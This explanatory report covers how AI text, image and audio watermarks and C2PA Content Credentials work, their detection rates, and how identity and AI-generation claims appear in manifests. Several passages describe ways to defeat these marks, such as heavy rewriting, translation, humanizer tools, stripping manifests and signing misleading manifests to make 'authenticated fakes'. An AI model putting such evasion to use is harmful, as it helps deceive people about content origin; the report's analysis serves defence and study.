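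Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text watermarks text by choosing each token in a tournament. It draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and uses the key and the preceding tokens to score each one. Candidates with higher scores advance through a series of rounds, called layers, and the winner becomes the next token. In unmarked text, the scores behave like coin tosses worth 0 or 1, with an average of one half. *Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on the research group blog Blopig, gives the detector's score for *n* tokens and *m* layers as *z* = (*ḡ* − ½) / √(1/(4*mn*)), where *ḡ* is the average. This is the green-token formula with *y* = ½ and *mn* tosses instead of *T* tokens.

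A drawback of using a fixed key is that the model tends to give similar answers when people repeat a question. OpenAI designed its watermark, textGrain, to keep more variety. The system prepares several adjusted sets of probabilities that average to the model's original ones. The key selects one set, and the model then makes a fresh random choice using those probabilities.

That extra randomness makes the mark harder to find after people edit the text. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, analyse a text of *n* tokens in which only a share *n*^(−*p*) still carries the mark, so a larger *p* means heavier editing. They assume that the chance of the next token not being the model's most likely one shrinks as *n*^(−*q*), so a larger *q* means more predictable text. In textGrain's basic setting, no test can reliably find the mark in long texts when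 *p* + *q* is above ½. An older design called Gumbel-max, in which the key fully determines each choice, remains detectable as long as 2*p* + *q* is below 1. With *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.4, a detector could still find a Gumbel-max mark but not a textGrain one. Randomness does not have to make detection this much harder, since Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also construct a toy scheme that keeps as much randomness and stays detectable where textGrain does not.

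### Text watermarks in use in 2026

Google has watermarked text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024. Fábrega and colleagues note that OpenAI also had a text watermark by then but held it back, reportedly in part because it might have reduced usage. According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026), OpenAI also argued that even a low rate of false positives would wrongly flag a great deal of text at its scale. OpenAI and Anthropic both introduced text watermarks in 2026 to comply with new EU rules.

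Anthropic announced its watermark, a version of SynthID-Text, in August. It applies worldwide, because the company had no durable way to limit it by region, and users cannot switch it off. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* currently lists models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. On six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control randomness.

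OpenAI followed in October but marks ChatGPT's text only in the EU. Businesses that use its models through the API can turn the watermark on anywhere in the world. It is off by default, so a bank that builds a customer service agent on the API will send unmarked emails unless it opts in. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations".

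The published detection rates support that description. Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two openly available models. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports figures from OpenAI's own tests on psychology text. Both sets of rates allow the detector to flag 1% of unmarked passages by mistake.

| Watermark and text | Marked passages found at 200 tokens | Marked passages found at 400 tokens |
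|---|---|---|
| Open-source SynthID-Text, general prose | 39% | 56–59% |
| OpenAI's textGrain, psychology | About 80% | About 95% |

The two rows do not show which watermark is better, because the models, texts and detectors all differ. Nemecek and colleagues also used a simple average score rather than the trained detector included in Google's release. Psychology probably favoured OpenAI's watermark, since OpenAI reports much lower detection rates for mathematics. When OpenAI tried 500 prompts on varied topics in all 24 official EU languages, which include English, detection ranged from 42.2% in Romanian to 69.0% in Spanish, so the rate for English was at most 69.0%. OpenAI has since strengthened the watermark in the languages that scored below 60%.

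Watermarks are even harder to detect in computer code. Nemecek and colleagues found that the detector's scores separated marked from unmarked code with an accuracy of 0.55 and 0.57, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark.

Many Claude users objected to the watermark because they expected it to make the writing worse. Nemecek and colleagues found no sign of that in prose. An AI judge called most pairs of watermarked and unmarked answers a tie. Watermarked answers had an overall win rate of 50.1% on one model and 51.5% on the other, where 50% would mean no preference. Watermarked code passed its tests as often as unmarked code on one model and 3.1 percentage points less often on the other. These results apply to the published method, and outsiders cannot repeat the comparison on Claude because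 Anthropic has not released matching answers with and without the watermark.

Ordinary recipients cannot check a text for Anthropic's or OpenAI's mark. Anthropic offers its detector to regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and similar groups, and to some businesses that must check their own output. OpenAI accepts applications from research institutions and, Rijo reports, keeps its detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". Google has open-sourced SynthID Text for developers, including a detector that can classify text as "watermarked", "unwatermarked" or "uncertain". But a detector needs the key used to create the watermark, so developers cannot use their copies to check for Gemini's.

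The separate keys also mean that a journalist who gets a negative result from Anthropic still can't tell whether the text came from Gemini, ChatGPT or an open model that adds no mark. About 190 organisations have signed the EU code, and Nemecek and colleagues found no shared system for checking their marks.

Editing weakens all of these watermarks. A detector can usually still find the watermark in a long passage after light edits, but generally not after thorough rewriting or translation. In OpenAI's tests, the detection rate dropped to 17% after a quarter of the words had changed. Watermarks therefore work best on text from people who have no reason to hide that they used AI.

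### Watermarks in images and audio

An image has much more room for a watermark than a short text does. It contains millions of colour values, and a generator can shift many of them slightly without any visible change. A detector looks for the pattern of shifts across the whole picture. Audio watermarks similarly change the sound in ways that listeners cannot hear.

Google's SynthID watermarks images, audio, video and text. OpenAI uses it for images and audio from ChatGPT and the OpenAI API, and adds signed metadata to the images. The metadata holds more detail about a file's history, but the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. Heavy cropping or compression can still make the watermark unreadable.

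Anyone can upload an image, an audio file or a PDF to OpenAI's public checking page, which looks for the company's own marks. A positive result means an OpenAI tool probably processed the file, but it does not show how much the tool changed or who used it. A negative result could mean that the file came from another company's model, that it predates the marks or that something removed them. OpenAI's help page gives detection rates for text but none for images or audio.

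For audio, OpenAI recommends clips of 10 to 60 seconds and warns that a short or heavily modified clip may show no signal. A scam call in which a cloned voice speaks for a few seconds over a compressed phone line could be both too short and too heavily modified to show one.

Anthropic's free file checker reads only signed metadata. When Claude draws a chart by writing code, the image file gets a signed record, but Anthropic does not describe a watermark like the one in OpenAI's images. If an official pastes a screenshot of the chart into a report, the record is lost. Charts like this also complicate what "AI-generated" means. *Rethinking Visual Provenance* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a service can mark a video it produced from code a person wrote. The mark would correctly show that the service took part, but it would not identify who wrote the code.

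### Detectors that work without a key

AI detectors such as Pangram work without the model provider's cooperation. Their makers train a classifier on examples of human and AI writing to recognize patterns that distinguish the two. For example, Anthropic mentions that AI models use the word "quietly" much more often than people do. The makers cannot set a detector's error rate by calculation, as a watermark's owner roughly can, because the rate depends on how much human and AI writing differ.

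Early detectors were poor. OpenAI's 2023 classifier correctly identified only 26% of the AI-written text in its test (*New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text*), and the company withdrew it within six months because of its low accuracy. The best detectors are now much more accurate. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared four detectors on a large collection of human and AI text. Pangram made almost no errors of either kind, and it was the only one that still caught AI text well when at most one in 200 human-written texts could be wrongly flagged.

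Pangram also performed largely as well on passages of fewer than 50 words, where a watermark has little signal, so it might detect AI use in a short personal email that a watermark would miss. Official alerts are harder because a person, a template or a model could each produce the exact words "Your card ending 4417 was used today", and no detector can distinguish identical texts.

Independent tests mostly support the good results on how often detectors wrongly flag human writing. Ruby (2026), in *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty*, tested Pangram on 1,226 passages from the forum LessWrong, all written before 2020 and chosen because they seemed likely to fool it. Pangram flagged none, so its true error rate on passages like these is probably below about 0.25%. *A flag is not a verdict* describes a 2026 study that tested four detectors on long papers, including some written before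 2019 by graduate students who were not native English speakers. Three of the detectors flagged none of the students' papers, although an older study of seven early detectors had found heavy bias against such writers.

A detector's average error rate can hide large errors on particular kinds of writing, which matters to an official whose department has its own peculiar style. In the clearest example, Brinsa (2026) divided Melville's novel into blocks and reports in *Moby-Dick Failed the AI Test or the Test Failed Moby-Dick* that the detector Pangram flagged 44% of it as AI. This was one commentator's test of one unusual book, so it is weak evidence of the error rate for modern letters.

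Detectors miss AI text more often than they mistake human text for AI. In the study of long papers, one detector's success rate fell to 22.5% and another's to 2.5% on AI text run through software designed to make it sound human. For a bank customer, a "human" result is therefore much weaker evidence than an "AI" result from the same detector.

### Why nobody can prove that no model was involved

A provider can confirm that a text came from its model because it runs the model and can mark the text as it generates it. Nobody is in the same position to confirm that a text involved no AI, because that would mean ruling out every model, including private copies that add no mark, at every stage from the first idea to the last correction. Gao and colleagues conclude that a missing mark does not prove that no AI contributed, and that a checking tool should be able to return no verdict.

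A digital signature can prove who signed a message without showing whether AI wrote it. Suppose a bank clerk retypes a model's draft into a blank document. The new file contains no metadata from the AI tool. If the draft had a watermark and was long enough, a detector could still find it, because the clerk kept the wording. Without a watermark, nothing in the file would reveal that AI wrote the text. The clerk could then add "I wrote this without AI" and sign the document. The valid signature would prove that the clerk made that statement, even though the statement is false.

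A camera that signs its photographs can show that its sensor recorded a scene and that nobody has changed the file since. The signature doesn't show whether the scene was real, because the camera will also sign a photograph of a screen displaying an AI-generated picture.

"Human-made" certificates rely on a third party to check an author's claim. A certifying body could ask for drafts, interview the author and run a detector before allowing a "human-made" logo on a book. The logo would show that the body had accepted the author's evidence, and readers would have someone to complain to if the claim proved false. That can deter lying, especially if the author signs a contract. But the certifier did not see the author write the book, and a detector helps only if the model's wording survives. *IDEALENS* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which human authors wrote 50 stories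 from AI-generated plans. The detector Pangram flagged 8% of them, so a certifier that relied on it would have passed 46 of the 50.

A writing log records when the author typed, deleted and pasted text. If it shows 600 words pasted at once, an editor has good reason to ask where they came from. Three hours of false starts and revisions make it more likely that the author composed the text. But the log covers only one document on one device, and the author may have had a model open on a phone. Signing the log would make later changes to it detectable, but it wouldn't show what was on the phone.

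Logs are still useful to an honest author who is falsely accused, since weeks of consistent drafts take a lot of work to invent. Supervision provides better evidence, because an examiner who puts candidates in a room without phones or computers controls what they can consult and can testify to that afterwards. But a tax office could hardly write all its letters under supervision, and the evidence would still depend on trusting the examiner.

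### When people and models write together

Much official writing is partly human and partly AI. A watermark on it can be misleading because it records only which words the model chose. If an official writes a notice in English and Claude translates it into Spanish, the official decides everything the notice says, but Claude chooses every Spanish word. The translation is therefore watermarked as fully as a notice that Claude invented.

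Proofreading has the opposite effect because most of the words remain the author's. In the earlier example, the model wrote all 200 tokens of the notice, and 90 were green, giving a *z* of 6.5. If the official wrote half of the tokens, the expected count would fall to 70 and *z* to 3.3. If the model changed only 20 tokens, the count would be 54 and *z* about 0.7, which is indistinguishable from chance. The score falls in proportion to the model's share of the text, so a notice half written by the official would need 800 tokens to score as high as the original.

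| How the notice came about | Watermark in the final text | Who decided what it says |
|---|---|---|
| An official writes it and a model translates it | Full strength | The official |
| An official writes it and a model corrects the grammar | Faint or absent | The official |
| A model drafts it and an official changes a few words | Probably detectable if the notice is long | Mostly the model |
| A model drafts it and an official rewrites it completely | Probably gone | Both |
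| A model supplies the plan and an official writes every word | None | Mostly the model |

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that text may trigger the detector even if Claude only proofread, formatted or translated it. Two days later, Anthropic said that a few grammar corrections might be too little to register. Both can be true, depending on how much Claude changed. Little is known about how often detectors flag such text. A detector's stated false-positive rate applies only to text with no watermark, and Nemecek and colleagues found few published error rates for human writing edited by a model.

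Knowing exactly what share of a text's words came from a model would not show whose ideas they express. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* argues that a watermark therefore cannot show whether someone's use of AI deserves criticism. Rajendhran and colleagues instead tried to detect where the ideas came from. Their program, IDEALENS, reduces a document to an outline of paraphrased points, which removes most of the original wording, and then estimates whether a person or a model came up with those points.

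In a controlled test, AI models wrote documents from human plans. As the plans became more detailed, the share of documents flagged by the detector IDEALENS fell from 95% to 7%, while another detector, Pangram, still flagged 92% of those written from the most detailed plans. IDEALENS flagged 68% of the 50 stories that people wrote from AI plans, more than Pangram did. The two detectors measure different things. IDEALENS is less reliable, however, because it missed about a third of those stories and its training labels came from Pangram's judgments of the prose.

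Pangram rated an August 2026 *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as 100% AI-generated, and Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI". Paul Gigot, who edits the newspaper's opinion pages, defended the piece as Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. Rajendhran and colleagues note that Gigot offered no evidence from the writing process, such as chat logs. IDEALENS gave a 98.3% probability that the ideas also came from AI, which its developers say is a prediction and not direct evidence of how Druckenmiller wrote the piece. Druckenmiller may have adopted a model's argument and sincerely agreed with it, in which case both Gigot and the detectors would be right.

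## What a Content Credential says about issuer and generation

An email signature can support a claim about who issued a message, and a watermark can support a claim about whether AI generated it. A Content Credential can hold both kinds of claim in one signed record attached to a file. The claims are in separate fields, so a valid credential may contain only one of them, or neither.

Suppose a health ministry publishes a poster about flu vaccination. A designer at the ministry writes the text and lays it over an AI-generated picture of a waiting room. Ideally, anyone who opened the poster's credential would see that the ministry issued the poster and that AI made the background. The ministry has to supply the first fact, and the image generator or the designer's software supplies the second.

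### The parts of a manifest

A Content Credential, technically called a *manifest*, consists of a set of assertions, a claim and a signature (C2PA, 2026, version 2.3 of the standard). An *assertion* is one statement about the file, such as which camera took a photograph or what edit a program made. The "claim" is a list of the assertions. "Signed list" is a clearer name for it, because "claim" is easy to confuse with a claim about origin or generation.

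| Part | What it would contain for the poster |
|---|---|
| Assertions | Statements that the program created a page, placed a background picture and added text |
| Hard binding (one of the assertions) | A hash of the poster file |
| Signed list | A hash of each assertion, including the hard binding |
| Signature | A value computed from the list with the design program's secret key |
| Certificate | The matching public key, with the names of the program and the company that makes it |

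The hard binding stops anyone from moving the poster's manifest to a different picture, because the hash would not match. The system also depends on the *trust list*, a list outside the file of the certificate authorities whose certificates a checking tool accepts.

A file can gain several manifests as it moves from one program to another. The newest is the *active manifest*, and its hash must match the current file. Older manifests describe earlier versions of the file or its *ingredients*, the other files that went into it. The waiting-room picture is an ingredient of the poster and may come with its own manifest from the image generator.

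### Signing and checking the poster

When the designer exports the poster, the program writes the assertions and hashes the file, leaving out the space where the manifest will go. It hashes each assertion, puts those hashes in the list and signs the list. As C2PA explains, the secret signing key belongs to the software or hardware that did the work. The program can also request a signed timestamp from an independent service. It then embeds the manifest in the poster file or stores it separately.

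A checking tool finds the active manifest, verifies the signature on the list and confirms that an authority on the trust list issued the certificate. A signed timestamp shows whether the certificate was valid when the program used it, so the poster can still pass after the certificate expires. The tool then recomputes the hashes of the assertions and the poster and compares them with those in the manifest.

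Each layer catches a different kind of tampering.

| What someone does to the poster | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Changes the vaccination date in the image | The file does not match the hard binding |
| Changes the assertion that AI made the background | The assertion does not match the signed list |
| Changes the assertion and updates the list | The list does not match the signature |
| Changes all of these and signs with a home-made certificate | Everything matches, but no authority on the trust list issued the certificate |
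| Changes the date, then exports the poster from another trusted program | Everything passes, under the other program's certificate |
| Deletes the manifest | There is nothing to check |

The re-exported poster passes because the check only shows that nobody has altered the file since the latest signature. The same thing happens innocently when someone crops a picture in a program that ignores manifests and then opens it in one that supports them. Under C2PA, the new signer implicitly vouches for the crop too. A fraudster who changes the vaccination date can therefore get a valid signature from a trusted program, though not from the ministry.

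C2PA calls a manifest that passes all of these checks "trusted", but the word applies only to the signer's certificate, not to the assertions.

Ingredients need a separate check because the poster file does not usually include the original background picture, and without it a viewer's tool cannot recompute the picture's hash. Instead, the design program checks the picture's manifest when the designer adds the picture, and records the result. Later viewers rely on the design program to have done this properly.

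### How a manifest records AI generation

The main field for the generation claim is digitalSourceType. Its values come from a vocabulary kept by the IPTC, a body that sets technical standards for news media. C2PA's July 2026 guide to labelling AI content lists three values for generative AI and one for human work.

| Value | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | A model made the whole item | The waiting-room picture |
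| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | Generative AI added to, corrected or enhanced existing material | A photograph from which AI removed a passer-by |
| compositeSynthetic | The item combines several elements, at least one of them from generative AI | The finished poster |
| humanEdits | A person made the change | The designer's correction of a date |

The two composite values overlap. C2PA's example of compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia, a human photograph combined with AI-generated imagery, would also fit the definition of compositeSynthetic. Two programs could therefore reasonably label the same poster differently.

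A bigger problem for anyone who reads the field is that its value often describes one action, not the whole file. Suppose the designer opens the finished waiting-room picture the next day and brightens it by hand. In C2PA's example of such an edit, the new manifest records that someone opened an existing file and then made an edit of type humanEdits. The only evidence of AI generation is in the ingredient's record, so a tool that read only the latest edit would miss it.

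The composite values also give little information about how much AI contributed. A ministry report in which a model corrected one sentence could have the same value as one in which it wrote three paragraphs. C2PA recommends marking the affected region when the software can identify it. One of its examples marks paragraphs 3 to 5 in the first section of a PDF as the work of an AI writing assistant. Another gives the coordinates of a rectangle in a photograph where AI removed a tree. For video, the record can combine a time range and an area, such as a speaker's face between 32.5 and 47 seconds.

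An additional assertion, ai-disclosure, describes the model. The software must state the model's type and can add its name, a link that identifies it and the level of human oversight, for which C2PA's sample value is "prompt_guided". The oversight field comes closest to what a reader of an official letter might want to know, but it describes how people took part in the generation, not whether an official checked the result before sending it.

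A manifest can also contain the prompt, reference pictures and settings that the designer gave the image generator. A journalist could then see that the designer had asked for an imaginary waiting room and had not altered a photograph of a real one. Prompts can contain personal information, so C2PA advises software makers to get the writer's consent before including a prompt.

All of these fields are declarations. IPTC's *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026) explains that tools which read the metadata do not run an AI check on the content, so they do not catch false values.

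A manifest without an AI value is weak evidence that no model took part. Since version 2.3, C2PA has recommended that software state whether its list of actions is complete. A complete list without an AI value is stronger evidence, because a program that records every action should also record its own use of AI. Even a complete list would not show that a designer had retyped a slogan from a chatbot.

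### Why the signer is usually a machine

The trust list covers the design program but not the ministry. C2PA made that choice in version 2.0, released in January 2024. Earlier versions allowed people and organisations as "actors" in a manifest. Version 2.0 removed them and introduced a default trust list for certificates issued to hardware and software. Quinn (2025), in a presentation for the IPTC, describes the change as removing all references to individual or organisational identity from the core standard.

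The *claim signer* in a Content Credential is typically an application, an online service or a device such as a camera. C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* calls this "machine" identity. The core standard now certifies tools, although it grew out of work by Microsoft and the BBC that set out to certify publishers.

C2PA says it made the change for privacy, since the standard can describe a file's history without naming anyone. The change also made trust easier to administer. To get a product on the list, a company must take it through C2PA's conformance programme, which assesses whether the product follows the standard and meets security requirements. Assessors can check whether a design program records an edit properly, but that check doesn't establish whether the program's user works for a health ministry.

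Version 2.0 also divided the signed list into "created" and "gathered" assertions. Created assertions are the claim signer's own statements, such as the design program's record that it placed a picture on the page. Gathered assertions come from elsewhere, and the claim signer explicitly does not make them. If the designer fills in a caption or ticks a box to declare the use of AI, the program can include that statement as gathered.

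The signature protects both created and gathered assertions from later changes, because both are on the list. They differ in who is responsible for them. Until version 2.3, the record of actions had to be a created assertion. Software may now gather it as well, so two posters can carry the same AI value, one from the program's own record and the other from something the program received.

An institution can still become the claim signer by putting its own publishing software through the conformance programme. The IPTC did this and signs the images on its blog with a certificate that C2PA's trust list covers. A ministry that builds its own publishing system could do the same. Most offices use commercial software, though, so the signature on their files will belong to the software's maker.

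### How an institution adds its name

To identify people and organisations, C2PA recommends an extension from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), a separate standards body. The extension adds an *identity assertion*, which the named person or organisation signs with their own key. The IPTC says the core standard covers the "how" and "what" of a file, and CAWG adds the "who".

The health ministry's publishing system would choose which assertions to endorse, put references to them in a small data structure, and sign that structure with the ministry's key. The signed structure then becomes another assertion in the manifest, and the design program signs the list that includes it. In a sample manifest from the Content Authenticity Initiative, the identity assertion is one of several entries and appears beside the record of actions.

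The poster then has two signatures. The program uses one to certify its record of how the poster was made. According to the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion*, readers should generally take the other to show that the named party authorised the file or actively took part in producing it. Authorising a file is close to issuing a message. Taking part is weaker evidence of who issued it, because an outside photographer who doesn't speak for the ministry could sign a picture the ministry used.

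The ministry's signature covers only the assertions it selects. To tie its name to this poster, the ministry has to sign the hash of the file. If it also signs the record of actions, it endorses the statement that AI made the background. If it doesn't, the manifest still contains the AI value, but only the design program has signed it. A viewer who sees the ministry's name and an AI notice in the same panel could easily assume that the ministry had signed the notice too.

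The ministry's certificate also needs a trust list, and C2PA's list of tools doesn't serve this purpose. For news organisations, the IPTC maintains the Verified News Publishers List. The IPTC confirms that an applicant publishes journalistic news but doesn't judge its quality or truth. CAWG requires every compliant checking tool to support the list. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Reading CAWG identity assertions* gives a news organisation or publisher as its example of who might use this kind of certificate.

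A health ministry is not a news publisher, so it would have to rely on another list. Quinn notes that C2PA's standard lets checking tools accept extra authorities but leaves the decision to each tool's maker. If tools treat identity certificates the same way, one might show the ministry as verified while another shows the signer of the same poster as unknown. Government websites avoid this problem because the major browsers accept largely the same certificate authorities.

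Adding an identity assertion is also harder than using software that signs by default. The IPTC says a suitable certificate costs between hundreds and low thousands of dollars or euros a year, and that most of the cost comes from connecting the signing system to existing software. In July 2026 it knew of only one commercial product, from Trufo, with built-in support for the method it recommends to publishers. Many files with valid credentials will therefore carry the name of a tool but not of an issuer.

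### Three names on one poster

A complete credential for the ministry's poster could contain three names, and a viewer might take any of them for the author.

| Party | Role | Where its name appears | What it vouches for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Runs the image generator | The signature on the background picture's own manifest | Its system made the picture |
| Claim signer | Makes the design program | The signature on the poster's manifest | The program recorded the steps it carried out |
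| Issuer | The health ministry | The identity assertion | The ministry authorised the poster |

The model provider may be missing even when the AI declaration is present. If the picture arrives with a manifest, the design program links to it from the ingredient's entry. Otherwise, the program can write the source type trainedAlgorithmicMedia in that entry, provided it knows where the picture came from. C2PA describes a nearly identical case, in which someone uses an AI picture with no credential as a background layer. The program can't do both, because an entry with a linked manifest and its own source type fails validation.

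One company can also fill two of these roles. If the designer made the whole poster in an AI company's app, that company would be both the model provider and the claim signer. Its name would appear prominently, although it had no part in deciding to publish the poster.

The poster's two claims can be present or absent in any combination.

| Ministry's identity assertion | AI value for the background | What a viewer learns |
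|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | The ministry authorised the poster, and someone declared that AI made the background |
| Present | Missing | The ministry authorised the poster, but the use of AI is unknown |
| Missing | Present | Someone declared that AI made the background, but anyone with the program could have issued the poster |
| Missing | Missing | A particular program exported the poster, and nobody has changed it since |

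All four posters can have a manifest that C2PA calls trusted. If an impostor used the same program to make a fake ministry poster with an AI background, the poster's manifest would look like the one with an AI value and no identity assertion. So would the manifest of a genuine poster from a ministry that had not bought a certificate.

The panel a viewer sees may not make this clear. According to the IPTC, clicking the "cr" mark on a LinkedIn image shows the tool used and the owner of the signing certificate. For the ministry's poster, that owner would be the company that makes the design program.

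C2PA and the IPTC differ on what people should infer when a file has no credentials. C2PA answers "Maybe" when asked whether to distrust such a file, and advises against judging any file purely on whether it uses the technology. The IPTC hopes that missing metadata will eventually suggest that content might not be trustworthy. The IPTC's view would make sense for a ministry that signed everything and told the public so, much as gov.sg works as a sender name because every agency uses it. As long as most genuine posters have no identity assertion, a missing one shows very little.

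Following the IPTC's advice to publishers can also remove the generation claim. To protect sources, the IPTC recommends "clean slate stamping", in which a publisher strips all earlier manifests from a file and adds a new one with only the details it is willing to attest. If the ministry did this to its poster and forgot to restate that AI made the background, the new manifest would name the ministry but contain no AI value. The origin claim would be as strong as before, and no check would reveal that the ministry had removed anything.

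### Letters, emails and text messages

Official messages often contain only text. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification added support for manifests in unstructured text, and the IPTC includes text among the formats that C2PA now covers. The latest version of the specification is 2.4.

Plain text has no separate place for metadata, so C2PA's method uses variation selectors, invisible Unicode characters that normally set the form of the character before them. There are 256, one for each value of a byte, so software can encode a whole manifest in them. A ministry could put such a manifest in a web page or the body of an email. The manifest would survive copying if every program involved kept the invisible characters, but its hash would match only if the reader copied exactly the text it covers.

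The method is impractical for text messages. A single SMS containing variation selectors has room for about 70 ordinary characters, and most selectors take up the space of two. Even a small manifest of 3,000 bytes would fill almost 90 messages. Identifying who sent a refund notice by SMS will still depend on the phone companies and registries that control sender names.

PDF letters are a much better fit because a PDF can hold a manifest, and the manifest can identify particular passages. A ministry could sign a letter with an identity assertion and mark the paragraphs that a model drafted. If the PDF has a labelled structure, the manifest can refer to those paragraphs by their labels. Otherwise it can locate them by page number and a rectangle on the page.

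The standard also covers live video, which a ministry might use for an emergency address. In July 2026 the IPTC reported successful demonstrations but no live service in regular use.

### The British and Ukrainian deployments

In October 2026, the UK government began a trial aimed mainly at the origin claim. Government Communications, which runs the trial, announced in *Content Credentials* that it would test the technology on some of its digital content over the following weeks. It said people could use free tools, such as Adobe's Inspect, to check who created the content, whether anyone had edited it or used AI to generate it, and whether it came from an official government channel.

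This in effect promises answers to both questions. The digitalSourceType field would show whether AI generated the content, if the software that made the file filled it in. The name of a government body would come from an identity assertion, or from the claim signer's certificate if the government signed with its own approved tool. Government Communications does not specify in its notice which of these it uses or whose name the credentials display. If the trial used ordinary commercial software without an identity assertion, the verified name would be the software company's. Anyone could check by opening one of the trial's files in the Inspect tool and seeing who signed it.

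The notice also overstates what a manifest can show. Government Communications writes that people can verify that content has not been "changed in a misleading way". The check detects that a file has changed since signing, but the IPTC notes that tools cannot tell a malicious change from an innocent one. A manifest also describes the file, not the account that posted it. A fraudster could copy a genuine government poster with its credential and post it above a link to a fake payment page, and the check would still identify the poster as the government's work.

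Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne, has been clearer about whose name appears. It launched a test version of Content Credentials for photographs on its website in July 2026, according to *BBC* (2026), a BBC statement published by the television trade site CEETV. Readers click a "cr" mark to see where an image came from and whether anyone has edited it. BBC engineers helped build the system, and the BBC's international charity paid for two cameras that sign photographs as they take them.

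Suspilne Ukraine reports that SSL.com gave it two kinds of certificate. It uses a C2PA certificate to sign the data about a photograph's origin and changes, and a CAWG certificate to identify itself as the publisher. A reader who opens the credential should therefore find the broadcaster's name in an identity assertion. Suspilne's team also passed C2PA's conformance process, so the claim signer is probably the broadcaster's own software.

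This is a strong claim about origin, but one of Suspilne's producers described it as a way to quickly distinguish the broadcaster's original content from synthetic content. To do that, readers would need the AI value as well as the publisher's name. The record is strongest for photographs from the two signing cameras, because it begins when the shutter opens. For a picture from an ordinary camera, the signed history can begin only when the file reaches software that supports manifests, so readers have to rely on the newsroom's account of anything that happened to it earlier.

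## When the signature and the watermark disagree

A picture can have a valid Content Credential that records only human edits, while a watermark in its pixels shows that it came from an AI system. Both checks can pass because they examine different things. The signature shows who vouched for the statements in the manifest and that nobody has changed them since, but not whether they are true. The watermark detector checks only the pixels.

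Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, call such a file an *authenticated fake*. They tested whether openly available tools could produce one and whether a public checking tool would detect it.

### One image with three histories

The researchers generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available model, with its built-in watermark turned off. They then marked every image with Pixel Seal, a watermark from Meta that hides 256 bits in a finished image. The detector reads the bits back, and the researchers treated the mark as present if at least 192 of the 256 (three-quarters) were correct.

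In an unmarked image, about 128 bits would be correct by chance, and 192 is eight standard deviations above that. On average, the detector recovered 50.2% of the bits from the unmarked images and 99.9% from the marked ones.

The researchers signed copies of each marked image with two manifests. The honest manifest recorded that an AI model had created the image. The misleading one recorded an edit in a photo program and gave no source type. They then gave three versions of one marked image to Content Credentials Verify, a public checking website.

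| Version of the image | What the website displayed |
|---|---|
| No manifest | No Content Credential |
| Honest manifest | AI-generated, with the model's name |
| Misleading manifest | Edited by a person, with no mention of AI |

All three versions contained the watermark, but the website does not check for one. The researchers had made the certificate themselves, and the website's only warning was that it did not recognise the issuer.

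The two manifests, as printed, differ in three places, although Nemecek and colleagues describe the difference as the omission of a single field. Besides omitting that field, the misleading manifest replaces "created" with "edited" and names a photo editor instead of the image model. No photo editor was used on the image, so the manifest contains a false statement as well as an omission.

The same contradiction could arise without a false statement. Someone could open an AI-generated picture in a commercial editor, retouch it and export it with a credential that accurately records the retouching. The researchers describe this case but did not test it with a commercial editor.

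They did test whether the watermark would survive ordinary processing before signing.

| Processing | Lowest share of bits recovered from any image |
|---|---|
| None | 97.3% |
| JPEG compression | 97.3% |
| Cropping by 10% and resizing | 90.2% |
| Simulated screenshot | 90.6% |

Every image stayed well above the 75% threshold, so saving, cropping or sharing a picture in these ways would not hide the contradiction from someone who checked for the watermark.

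### Checking both together

Nemecek and colleagues propose running both checks and comparing the results. They sort files into four states and split the fourth by whether the manifest discloses AI use.

| Valid manifest | AI watermark | State |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | "Silent zone": neither check provides evidence |
| No | Yes | "Fragile provenance": a sign of AI, but no signed history |
| Yes | No | "Authenticated content": a signed history that the watermark does not contradict |
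| Yes | Yes | "Verified synthetic" if the manifest discloses AI, "authenticated fake" if it does not |

The joint check classified all 3,500 test files correctly. These were 500 with neither signal, 500 with only a watermark, 500 with an honest manifest, and 2,000 authenticated fakes, 1,500 of which had gone through one of the three kinds of processing.

The perfect score mainly shows that Pixel Seal survived the processing, because once software has read both signals correctly, the state follows from the table. The researchers also controlled both signals and knew which watermark to look for, while a newsroom often would not know which one to look for. The experiment tested only one watermark, and only on images.

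The self-made certificate also matters, because it let the researchers sign any statement they liked. No approved authority had issued it, so the test files were valid but not "trusted" in C2PA's sense. A commercial editing program on the trust list writes much of the record itself, so a user might find it harder to insert a false statement.

The test set included no files with a valid manifest but no watermark, the group to which most genuine signed photographs would belong. The experiment therefore did not measure how often the joint check would wrongly flag a signed photograph. If an attacker removed the watermark from an authenticated fake, the fake would also fall into this group and pass the joint check. Nemecek and colleagues consider that failure arguably more dangerous than the contradiction itself.

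The check could also wrongly flag honest work. As described, it counts a manifest as disclosing AI only if it contains the value trainedAlgorithmicMedia. A designer who combined a photograph with an AI-generated sky might correctly use one of the composite values instead. If the sky's watermark remained readable, the check would classify the picture as an authenticated fake. A better version would accept every value that indicates AI use and search the manifests of a file's ingredients as well as its newest manifest.

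### Whether the standard permits the omission

Nemecek and colleagues write that the C2PA standard permits the missing field because it does not require signers to declare AI generation. This is true only for some files.

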